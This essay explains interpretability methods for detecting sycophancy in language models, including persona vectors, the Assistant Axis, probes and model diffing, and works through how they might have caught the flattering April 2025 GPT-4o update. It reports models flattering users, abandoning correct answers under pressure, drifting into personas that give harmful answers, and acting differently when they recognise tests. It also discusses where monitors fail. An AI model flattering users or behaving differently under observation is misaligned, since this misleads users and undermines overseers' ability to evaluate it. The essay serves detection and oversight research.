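A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer updates these numbers by adding its output to them. Most of these experiments use the residual stream after one chosen layer.

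Chen and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in 2025 under the name persona vectors, and Lambert sets out its steps. Researchers begin with a short description of a trait, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. From this, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then answers questions under both kinds of prompt. For each reply, the researchers average the activations over all its tokens. They then average across the replies in each group and subtract:

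v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

The result, v, is the trait direction. Researchers test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. If adding v makes replies more flattering and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction influences the model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it. Researchers usually keep the direction from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

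Researchers can then project any new activation onto the direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the flattering replies average (4, 3) while the candid ones average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new activation of (2, 1) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The candid average projects to −0.2 and the flattering average to 4.8, so the new activation lies a little under halfway from the candid average to the flattering one.

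A model may ignore an instruction to flatter, and including the resulting replies in the average would make the direction less accurate. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had a model write 100 replies for each trait, using 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A judge model scored each reply for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded replies that scored too low on either.

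### Before the reply or during it

Researchers can project activations from the reply or from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. According to Lambert, the projection at that last token predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait.

The choice of where to measure the projection matters most when comparing two checkpoints. The words a model has already written affect its later activations, so opening with "What a brilliant idea" influences the activations for the rest of the reply. Because two checkpoints write different replies, an average over the replies mixes the difference in weights with the difference in text. At the last prompt token, both checkpoints have processed the same text, so only their weights can make the projections differ. However, a projection at this point only predicts the model's behavior, and researchers still have to check it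 against what the model writes.

Some researchers also build the direction itself from activations at the last prompt token. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts encouraging each trait and five discouraging it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 activations on each side without generating any responses. The method takes less compute, but without responses, researchers can't discard the cases in which the model would have ignored the instruction. The direction may therefore partly reflect the instruction to flatter.

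### The Assistant Axis in detail

Lu and colleagues averaged activations over many replies to build the axis that runs from the ordinary assistant to ghosts and hermits. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (B stands for billion parameters). Each model played 275 roles, from editor to hive, and answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the same questions as itself, for another 1,200 replies. An AI judge removed the replies in which the model had not taken on its role.

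The researchers then looked for the direction that accounted for most of the difference between roles. In all three models, fantastical characters were at one end and jobs such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. Each model's default was almost at the consultant end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation during default replies minus its average activation during role-played replies.

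To study drift, they invented five users for each of four areas and had the AI model Kimi K2 write 20 topics for each user. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in separate runs. The models under study had no system prompt, and they drifted in therapy-like and philosophical conversations but only slightly in coding and writing, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning to find out what moved the models. The latest message predicted a model's position well but explained only about 10% of its movement since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near their default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away from it.

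Movement between two replies also depends on the message before last, which the prediction left out, so the low figure for movement is less surprising. If a model's position depended entirely on the latest message, that message would explain half the variation in movement when successive messages were unrelated. It would explain only 10% when successive messages were similar enough that the positions they led to had a correlation of 0.8. The published figures are therefore consistent with a model that responds afresh to each message.

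These results don't prove that earlier turns are unimportant. Each simulated user was reacting to the model's previous replies, so the latest message partly reflected the earlier conversation. To isolate the effect of history, researchers have to keep the latest message fixed, as in the experiment with Lee, where GPT-4o's answers to identical messages became riskier as the history grew.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis predicts harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten questions to create 2,750 first turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model then gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance from the default assistant doesn't show which other character the model is playing. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant,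 and the demon gave more harmful answers.

Sycophancy sometimes appears when a model's activations are far from their default. In one test conversation, a user who believed they were developing a new theory of AI sentience mentioned to Qwen 3 32B that their family was worried. The model's activations were far from their default by then, and it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the conversation while holding the activations closer to the assistant end, the model gave more cautious answers.

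### Why the axis cannot judge a default

The Assistant Axis measures distance from a model's own default, so it is suited to finding drift from that default but not faults in the default itself. In a simplified example, the first of two numbers represents how assistant-like a reply is, and the second represents how flattering it is. The default starts at (10, 0), and the average role is at (0, 0). Training then makes the default more flattering, moving it to (10, 4), and leaves the roles unchanged.

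If a researcher recomputes the axis on the new model, it points from the roles towards (10, 4). The flattering default projects to 10.8 on this axis, at the assistant end. A candid reply at (10, 0) projects to only 9.3, so it looks like a slight drift away from normal, even though the flattering default is the fault.

Keeping the old axis would not help in this example, because flattery is at a right angle to it and the default projects to 10 both before and after training. Only a separate direction for flattery, taken from the earlier model and kept fixed, would show the rise of 4. Lu and colleagues suggest that future work could do something similar by tracking how training data moves a model along various persona directions, to understand how the default forms.

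Their own results have other limits. None of the three models was among the most capable available, and AI models played all the users in the drift experiment. In using the axis, the researchers also assume that being the assistant corresponds to a straight line in the activations, which they think is only partly true.

### Separate directions for praise and agreement

Representing sycophancy may take more than one direction in a model's activations. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a true claim. In sycophantic praise, the model gives the user exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is right. The study used nine sets of simple questions about arithmetic and facts, such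 as which country a city is in, and kept only the questions that the model could answer correctly without a suggested answer.

Each direction's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect direction gives 1. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement were hard to tell apart in layers 5–15, where the AUROC was about 0.6–0.8. In layers 20–30 it was above 0.97. The model's activations therefore distinguish agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood, even when the words of the reply are the same.

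The angles between the directions are consistent with this. The cosine of the angle is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat in the last layers. The cosine between the direction for praise and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

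The researchers then used steering to change one behaviour without changing the others much. Each cell below gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, followed by the average of the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
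| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The results for agreement are stronger than those for praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues confirmed that the two kinds of agreement were separate on 2,451 harder questions about common misconceptions, though the effects were weaker there. They did not test naturally occurring praise. In their main dataset, they inserted compliments into the replies and recorded activations at the end of the sentence. The resulting direction detects praise already in the text and may be worse at predicting praise before the model has written anything.

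The compliments were also directed at the user, for example saying that they are fantastic or have asked an insightful question. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that most sycophantic praise instead exaggerates the quality of the user's work. GPT-4o's reply about excrement on a stick did this. A direction built from compliments to the person might miss some of this praise.

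Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain how this fits with these findings. A direction made from mixed examples overlaps with all the behaviours in the mixture, so steering along it changes several at once. This is convenient for steering, but the projection onto such a direction can't show which behaviours changed. Suppose praise and sycophantic agreement lie at right angles and the broad direction runs halfway between them. The projection rises by 1.4 whether praise alone rises by 2 or both rise by 1. If praise rises by 2 and agreement falls by 2, the projection does not change.

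### Giving way under pressure

A model may also answer correctly and then abandon its answer when the user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers asked 817 factual questions and then expressed polite doubt, for instance by asking whether the model was sure. Gemma gave up 40.7% of its correct answers, and Llama 51.7%.

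The researchers trained linear probes, which learn a weight for each number in the activations, to distinguish cases where a model gave way from cases where it held firm. The best probe on Gemma's residual stream, at layer 15, was 99.6% accurate. This figure needs some caution because, in the researchers' example, the model that gives way begins by apologising, so any probe that reads activations from the second answer could partly be detecting the apology.

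A probe that detects the behaviour well also does not necessarily help change it. When the researchers steered Llama along the probe direction in the residual stream, its accuracy after the user's objection rose only from 37.2% to 39.0%. When they steered a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, it rose to 49.3%. An instruction to stay truthful did almost as well, at 48.2%. In Gemma, steering the attention heads had a clearer advantage, reaching 53.6% against 48.1% for the instruction.

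*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed it. The best steering direction was closer to the difference between the two averages, which the standard recipe calculates. Successful steering therefore does not guarantee accurate measurement, so researchers who want to measure a trait need to test how well the direction detects it.

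Genadi and colleagues did not compare giving in with praise, so the nearest evidence comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues. They steered Qwen3-30B in conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief for up to five turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. Neither kind of steering changed how often the model praised the user. Giving in during a conversation therefore seems closer to agreement than to flattery, but nobody in these studies tested whether a direction for giving in matches one for agreeing in a first reply.

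### Comparing a model before and after training

Nghiem and colleagues tracked whole models through training along fixed directions, which comes closest among these experiments to comparing the defaults of two checkpoints. Before fine-tuning each model, they derived directions from it for seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and harmlessness. At every later checkpoint, they gave the model the same 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations at the last prompt token and projected the average onto the seven directions. This gave seven numbers per checkpoint, each measuring the change from the original model along one direction.

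One experiment tested whether seven numbers read from a model's activations could be used to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored replies were misaligned. A statistical model trained on other fine-tuning runs then used the seven numbers to classify 468 new checkpoints. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. When the numbers came from seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

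The seven numbers together worked much better than a single direction for "evil", made from replies in the standard way. That direction missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Even harmless training can move activations along trait directions. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on harmless answers to questions about extreme sports, its activations moved 72% as far along the seven directions as they did with dangerous answers to the same questions, yet the model hardly misbehaved. A rise along one trait direction is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless it exceeds what harmless training produces.

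This experiment provides little evidence about the sycophancy direction in particular. Using only the directions for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) led to the same decisions as using all seven, and the researchers regard the seven as a joint description rather than separate measurements of each trait. They used only supervised fine-tuning and leave open whether reinforcement learning produces the same pattern.

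A detector trained on runs that began with a healthy model also failed on runs that began with a misaligned one, and retraining it did not fully solve the problem. Measuring change from the sycophantic March model may therefore be harder than the headline accuracy suggests, because that starting point was already faulty.

### Whether a direction survives retraining

A direction taken from one checkpoint is useful for measuring a trait in another only if it still represents that trait there. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this for sycophancy and three other traits in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They found usable directions after only 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest usable direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction from the end of pre-training, and directions from later checkpoints were steadily more similar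 to that final one. Directions from very early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The findings broadly held in a second model, Apertus-8B.

Steering can succeed with an imprecise direction, so this doesn't show that projections remain accurate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested accuracy more directly, but for harmful requests rather than sycophancy. Tsatsos trained probes on four pre-trained models, using 450 prompts, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was distilled, meaning it had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning.

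The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the original prompts and 0.053 on 2,474 new ones. In the distilled models, 38 directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts. A direction can therefore rotate noticeably between checkpoints and still be useful.

An unchanged AUROC does not show that a model's default stayed the same, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts within one model. If retraining raised every prompt's score by 2 points, the model's average would rise, but the ranking and the AUROC would not change. The successful transfer shows that the direction still separates harmful from harmless prompts, but not that a score of 5 means the same amount of the trait in both models.

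Nghiem and colleagues ran into this problem. They took detectors developed on models fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights and applied them to models in which all the weights had changed. The detectors still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, but at the old threshold they missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones. To solve this, a researcher can check the projections against behaviour in both checkpoints, for example by confirming that human raters find replies with equal scores about equally flattering.

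The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A sycophancy probe applied to the last prompt token could similarly respond to the user's excited tone rather than to the model's inclination to flatter. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints removes much of this problem, because the tone is then the same for both.

Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available examples had barely changed in a preliminary run. The cosine similarity between their activations and those of the original models on the same prompts was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. If training on users' clicks changes activations as little as reinforcement learning did here, a change in the model's default could be hard to find.

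A high cosine similarity does not rule out a meaningful shift, though. Two activations of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 differ by about 2. That would be a large change if most of it lay along the sycophancy direction and flattering and candid replies were only 5 apart along that direction.

### Do narrow test cases exaggerate?

Most of these experiments use models that researchers have deliberately trained on one unusual thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how much easier this makes it to detect what a model was trained on. They studied 33 such models, including some that had learned false facts about baking, a love of cats or a habit of giving bad medical advice. They ran each model, before and after this training, on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations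 across the texts, separately for each of the first five token positions.

Even on these texts, when the researchers translated the differences into words, 20–80% of the top words were relevant to the training topic. An AI agent that had these clues and could put five prompts to both models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

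Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. When the researchers added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data, the agents' average grade fell below the level for identifying the general aim. They concluded that the strong traces come from overfitting to examples that all share a theme, and warned against treating narrow test cases as realistic stand-ins for broader training.

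The warning also applies to Nghiem and colleagues' results, since each of their fine-tuning runs used 1,000 examples from one dataset. A commercial update combines many kinds of data and several rewards, so any shift towards sycophancy would probably be smaller relative to the other changes. But Minder and colleagues were testing whether an agent could discover an unknown change. Researchers who already suspect sycophancy can measure along the sycophancy direction alone and average over hundreds of prompts, which should let them detect a smaller shift than such an agent could.

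## What first-turn activations of the April and March models would have shown

OpenAI has not released the weights of HH, the April model, or GG, the March model it restored, so outsiders could not have compared their activations. OpenAI had both checkpoints but has published no such comparison, so any account of the result is a prediction. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, HH's activations should have been further along a sycophancy direction than GG's as soon as each model had processed an opening message, before it had written a word.

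Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes giving two models the same prompts and measuring how their activations differ. HH and GG were both versions of GPT-4o and so presumably shared an architecture, which would have let OpenAI compare their activations number by number.

### How to set up the comparison

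OpenAI would have needed to keep everything except the weights the same, giving both checkpoints identical opening messages in new chats, with the same system prompt and no stored memories. The researchers would choose a layer and a trait direction in advance. They could compute the direction from GG as the difference between two average activations, the method Lambert describes, and use the same direction for HH.

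Call the checkpoint M and the opening message x. The projection is

p_M(x) = h_M(x) · v,

where h_M(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and v is the trait direction, scaled to length 1. The first-turn baseline is the average over all the opening messages:

B_M = average of p_M(x).

The shift between the checkpoints is the difference between their baselines:

shift = B_HH − B_GG.

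Drift is how far a checkpoint has moved from its own baseline by a later turn t:

drift_M(t) = average projection at turn t − B_M.

Under this definition, a model that flatters from the start and never changes has a high baseline and no drift.

The later turns should come from conversations that begin with the same opening messages, and every conversation should have the same number of turns. In the drift experiment by Lu and colleagues, the average for each turn covered only the conversations that reached that turn. If emotional conversations last longest, such an average can rise only because the others have ended.

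*Don't Blame The Preferences* sets the zero point of its projections separately for each checkpoint, at the average for that checkpoint's training data, and warns that the resulting values can't be compared across checkpoints. This method works for ranking datasets within one model. If OpenAI used it to compare the March and April models, it could remove the shift they were looking for, because a model that had become more flattering everywhere would also have a higher zero point.

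Opening messages from real chats would be better than ones written for the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of standard test, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and its activations may change too. GPT-4o was an older model and may have been worse at recognising tests, but OpenAI had plenty of real messages to sample from.

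### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GG's first-turn baseline is 1.0 and HH's is 1.6, which makes the shift 0.6. For each of 400 opening messages, the researchers subtract GG's projection from HH's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the shift is

1.2 / √400 = 0.06.

The shift is ten standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.72, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which messages were chosen.

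This precision depends on giving both checkpoints the same messages. Some messages are more likely to get praise than others, so the projections within each checkpoint might have a standard deviation of 3. If HH and GG had each received a different random set of 400 messages, the standard error would have been about 0.21, and the same shift would have been less than three standard errors from zero.

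A shift can be ten standard errors from zero and still be too small for users to notice. If GG's activations averaged 0 before candid replies and 5 before flattering ones, a shift of 0.6 would cover 12% of the distance. The researchers would have to compare the projections with ratings of the models' subsequent replies to find out how much a shift of that size affects them.

The same average could also come from a shift on only some of the messages. Suppose a quarter of the 400 messages ask for reassurance. If HH averaged 2.4 higher than GG on those 100 and no higher on the other 300, the overall average difference would still be 0.6, and the standard deviation could still be 1.2. The result could therefore come from a general change in the default or from a policy of flattering people who seem to want it. To distinguish the two, the researchers would need to report neutral messages separately.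 With 300 of them and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to detect a shift of 0.6.

Now suppose that the April training had left first replies alone and only made the model drift faster.

| Case | First-turn baseline | Average at turn 20 | Drift by turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| HH with a raised default | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| HH with faster drift only | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

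The two versions of HH are identical at turn 20, so only the first-turn baseline shows whether the April training changed how HH starts a conversation or how it develops during one.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the flattery make different predictions about neutral opening messages, and further runs can separate the ones that predict no shift there.

| Explanation | Shift on neutral opening messages | Further result that would support it |
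|---|---|---|
| General shift in the default | HH is higher than GG | The gap persists at later turns and under different system prompts |
| Conditional policy | Little or none | HH is higher on openings that ask for reassurance |
| System-prompt effect | None while both have the same prompt | Replacing the new prompt with the old one raises both checkpoints |
| Memory effect | None while memory is off | HH rises more than GG when both receive the same notes about a user |
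| Drift | None | HH rises faster than GG as conversations continue |

The researchers would have to repeat the first-turn run with the old system prompt, with the new one and with none. If HH had learned to flatter mainly when the old prompt instructed it to match the user's tone, the shift would be large with that prompt and small without it. If they ran only the old prompt, the shift would look like a general change in the default.

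The most likely result is a mixture. HH would probably have been higher than GG on neutral openings, because OpenAI believed that the signal restraining sycophancy had lost influence, which would affect ordinary messages as well as emotional ones. The shift would probably have been larger on openings that asked for approval, since users who want praise are the most likely to reward it. HH may also have drifted faster. The direction of the first-turn shift is easier to predict than its size, which OpenAI's public statements don't cover.

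### Giving both checkpoints the same replies

Later turns are harder to compare because the two checkpoints write different replies. If HH calls the soggy cereal café brilliant, that praise becomes part of its input at the next turn, and the user may answer more excitedly. HH's later projections would then reflect the changed conversation as well as the changed weights.

A second run could separate the two. The researchers would give both checkpoints the same finished transcripts, including the replies, so neither would generate any text. They would then record the projection at the end of each user message.

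Suppose the gap between HH and GG grows from 0.6 at the first turn to 1.4 at turn 20 when each model writes its own replies. If the gap stays at 0.6 when both process the same transcripts, the other 0.8 came from the changed wording, including the users' warmer messages. If it still grows to 1.4, HH's weights respond more strongly than GG's to the same conversation, which is drift in a stricter sense.

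The result may depend on which model's replies are in the transcripts. HH might react little to GG's sober answers and a great deal to praise it had written itself, so the researchers should use transcripts from both models.

OpenAI has since tried something similar with text. Williams and colleagues took real conversations from one model's deployment, cut each off after a chosen user message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave once released. For GPT-5.4, using conversations from its predecessor's deployment instead of its own changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Technical differences between the test and the live product caused larger errors. Conversations that another model helped write can therefore serve as test material, but a change of up to that size matters when the expected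 difference is small.

### Choosing the reference checkpoint

The difference between HH and GG would understate the fault, because GG was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Suppose the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a baseline of 0.4. The whole rise to HH's 1.6 would be 1.2, and the difference between HH and GG would capture only half of it. OpenAI would have needed a series of earlier checkpoints to see that the March update had already made the model more sycophantic.

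In a longer series of checkpoints, each step back brings in more unrelated changes, and a direction taken from one checkpoint may fit a distant one less well. An older checkpoint also doesn't necessarily have a good default, since even the oldest may have flattered people.

A default is miscalibrated when it differs from what the developer intended, which no earlier checkpoint defines. OpenAI could have set the target by asking raters which of a model's replies met the company's written guidelines, then averaging the projections that preceded those replies. If that average had been 0.5, GG would have been 0.5 too high and HH 1.1 too high, so restoring GG would have removed just over half of the excess.

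### Whether the direction still measures flattery

A fixed direction is useful only if it represents sycophancy in both checkpoints. In the experiments by Tsatsos, the direction for harmful requests rotated by up to 35° between related models. If the sycophancy direction rotated that far between GG and HH, projecting onto the old direction would capture only about 82% of a movement along the new one, because the cosine of 35° is 0.82. The projection might also include changes unrelated to flattery.

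OpenAI could check for this by building a second direction from HH and projecting both checkpoints onto both directions. If HH scored higher on both, rotation would be an unlikely explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that two sycophancy directions built from different examples in the same checkpoint had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.96, or an angle of about 16° to 27°, so an angle of 20° between the directions from GG and HH could come from the choice of examples alone.

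Intended warmth could also be measured as flattery. OpenAI wanted the April update to feel more intuitive, so HH may have become friendlier in ways the company considered an improvement. The direction in *Don't Blame The Preferences* was at least partly associated with a cheerful tone. The datasets that scored highest for sycophancy tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

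To reduce this problem, researchers could build the direction from pairs of equally warm replies. Both would praise the café owner's courage in leaving a dull job, but only one would mention that few people pay for soggy cereal. The difference between the averages would depend less on tone and more on whether the model withholds bad news. Researchers could use a separate direction for warmth to check whether HH had simply become friendlier.

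The direction also needs to be tested on GPT-4o itself. The same researchers built theirs from multiple-choice questions about opinions and used it to steer replies to 20 open-ended prompts, which a judge scored for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Steering raised the average score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 (standard error 3.4) in OLMo 3. A method that works in two model families can fail in a third, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it would work in GPT-4o.

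### How large a shift should raise an alarm

Every update changes a model's activations, so a reliably measured shift does not show that anything is wrong. OpenAI would also have needed to know how far ordinary updates moved the baseline.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, dealt with the same problem in a behavioural test. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and tested whether each had become more sycophantic, more deceptive or worse in other ways. With 200 questions per test, a rise of half a percentage point in the rate of bad answers could be statistically significant. They therefore also required the rise to exceed what harmless training produces.

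To estimate that, they fine-tuned each model on six sets of factual questions and answers, in subjects such as astronomy and law. They set the threshold at the average change across the six runs plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They chose the multiple separately for each model so that no more than about 5% of held-out harmless runs would raise a false alarm.

A similar rule for HH would depend on how many ordinary updates OpenAI had measured. If ordinary shifts follow a normal distribution, and OpenAI accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is

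m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of earlier shifts, m is their average, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that grows when n is small. Suppose that m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. After three ordinary updates the threshold is 0.77, after six it is 0.54, and after twenty it is 0.45.

HH's shift of 0.6 would therefore not raise an alarm if OpenAI had measured only three earlier updates, even though it is ten standard errors from zero. Testing more opening messages would not help, because it would measure each shift more precisely without showing how much updates normally differ.

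OpenAI released few updates to GPT-4o, but measuring the many unreleased candidates for the April update could have provided more data. For comparison, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models, although 504 of them come from pre-training, when models change much more than in a routine update.

Using the candidates would also be risky because, if most of them had been trained on users' clicks, their shifts would include the fault and a flattering model would look normal. The March update could distort the record in the same way. To avoid this, OpenAI would have needed some versions trained without the clicks, which would also have served as the missing ablation.

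Comparing live conversations before and after a launch would be a poor substitute. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and the typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. System prompt updates account for some of that variation, and changes in what users write may also contribute. Using identical opening messages avoids both problems.

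### Would a text test have been enough?

OpenAI probably did not need activations to catch this fault. It had no test for sycophancy, and a simple one would have been to give both checkpoints the same 400 opening messages and count the flattering replies. If GG flattered in 20% of first replies and HH in 50%, the same invented rates used earlier for the two system prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 percentage points. The 30-point rise would then be more than nine standard errors from zero, which is nearly as clear as the result from activations and far easier to explain.

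One argument for using activations is that researchers can measure them before the model replies. A model may answer the same message candidly once and fawningly the next time, so researchers using a text test have to sample several replies and have someone judge them. The projection at the end of the prompt is the same each time and does not depend on a judge, who might miss well-disguised flattery. But researchers can trust the projection only after checking that it predicts what the model writes, so OpenAI would have had to build the text test anyway.

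Activations might also reveal smaller shifts than a text test would. With 400 messages, an increase in flattery from 20% to 23% would be only about one standard error. Making it three would take about 3,400 messages, a trivial number for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people. The extra sensitivity would matter more to outside auditors with a small budget, or to engineers who want to check every minor adjustment during training. No published measurements show that a projection would detect a smaller change in GPT-4o's flattery than a careful text test would.

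The most attractive argument is that some methods can list what changed between two models without anyone naming a trait to look for. OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy, so such a method might have helped. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) write in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that it could hypothetically have flagged the April update before its public release. They make this remark in their introduction and did not test the method on any version of GPT-4o.

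Their method trains a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models using a common list of features, some belonging to both models and others to only one. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B without specifying in advance which features to look for, and found one in Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese government narratives and one in Llama that controlled claims of American superiority.

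A crosscoder might still have missed the change from GG to HH. Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their version to find features that only one model has, but both GG and HH flattered people, so sycophancy would probably have been a shared feature that had become stronger in HH. Sycophancy might also not appear as a single feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a sycophancy direction for Llama separately and compared it with all 131,072 features that the crosscoder had learned, and the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. They could still transfer the direction to Qwen by combining several shared features, and it made Qwen's replies sycophantic. The shared features together therefore represented sycophancy, but an engineer reading through a list of changed features might not have recognised it.

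Other methods also work without a named trait. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, then has a language model interpret each direction from the prompts that activate it. Minder and colleagues used another, but it revealed little about ordinary chat training. The April update was more like that training than like their narrow test cases.

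Researchers can also compare models without naming a trait by using text alone. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model then described how each pair of replies differed, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into general claims. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found undocumented changes, including an increase in replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. Since the method detected this change, it could probably also have detected that HH kept calling its users geniuses.

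The method failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the model almost never expressed the assumption in its replies to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. This is a good reason to study activations for hidden traits, but it has little bearing on HH, whose flattery was visible in its replies.

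The forecasting method that OpenAI published in 2026 is a more ambitious text test. Williams and colleagues sampled real conversations and had the new model write only the next reply, so their tests covered both opening messages and later turns. They applied the method to four versions of GPT-5. When the rate of banned content changed by at least half after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests built from difficult prompts.

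It can still miss a change similar to April's. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged emotional reliance, close to the previous model's 12.6, but the actual figure was 32.1. Such replies are rare, though, while flattery in April 2025 was apparently common enough for many users to notice it within a day. A much cruder version of the same test would probably have detected it.

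### Warnings from the training data

OpenAI might have had a warning even before it trained HH. Chen and colleagues' forecasting system estimates whether fine-tuning on a dataset will make a model worse. A language model inspects the examples and rates how consistently they encourage a particular fault and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour. A statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the fault generally appears after training and how often the target model already shows it.

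It achieved an AUROC of 0.801 on new datasets and on more capable models than it had learned from. That is well above guessing, but it was right only 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of faults and non-faults. General-purpose models did much worse when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65.

A forecast takes far less compute than training a model, and it can show which examples to remove. For the April update, though, it would have been less reliable than a comparison of finished checkpoints. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies during training, so engineers cannot inspect all the relevant text beforehand. They could have inspected the replies that users had liked and perhaps noticed how much praise those contained, but the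 effect also depended on how much weight training gave users' clicks.

The training data can also look harmless. In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, preference training made a model more sycophantic even though the preferred replies seldom endorsed users' false claims. Someone searching the data for flattering examples could have missed the cause, but testing the finished model would have revealed the sycophancy.

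### What a first-turn test would miss

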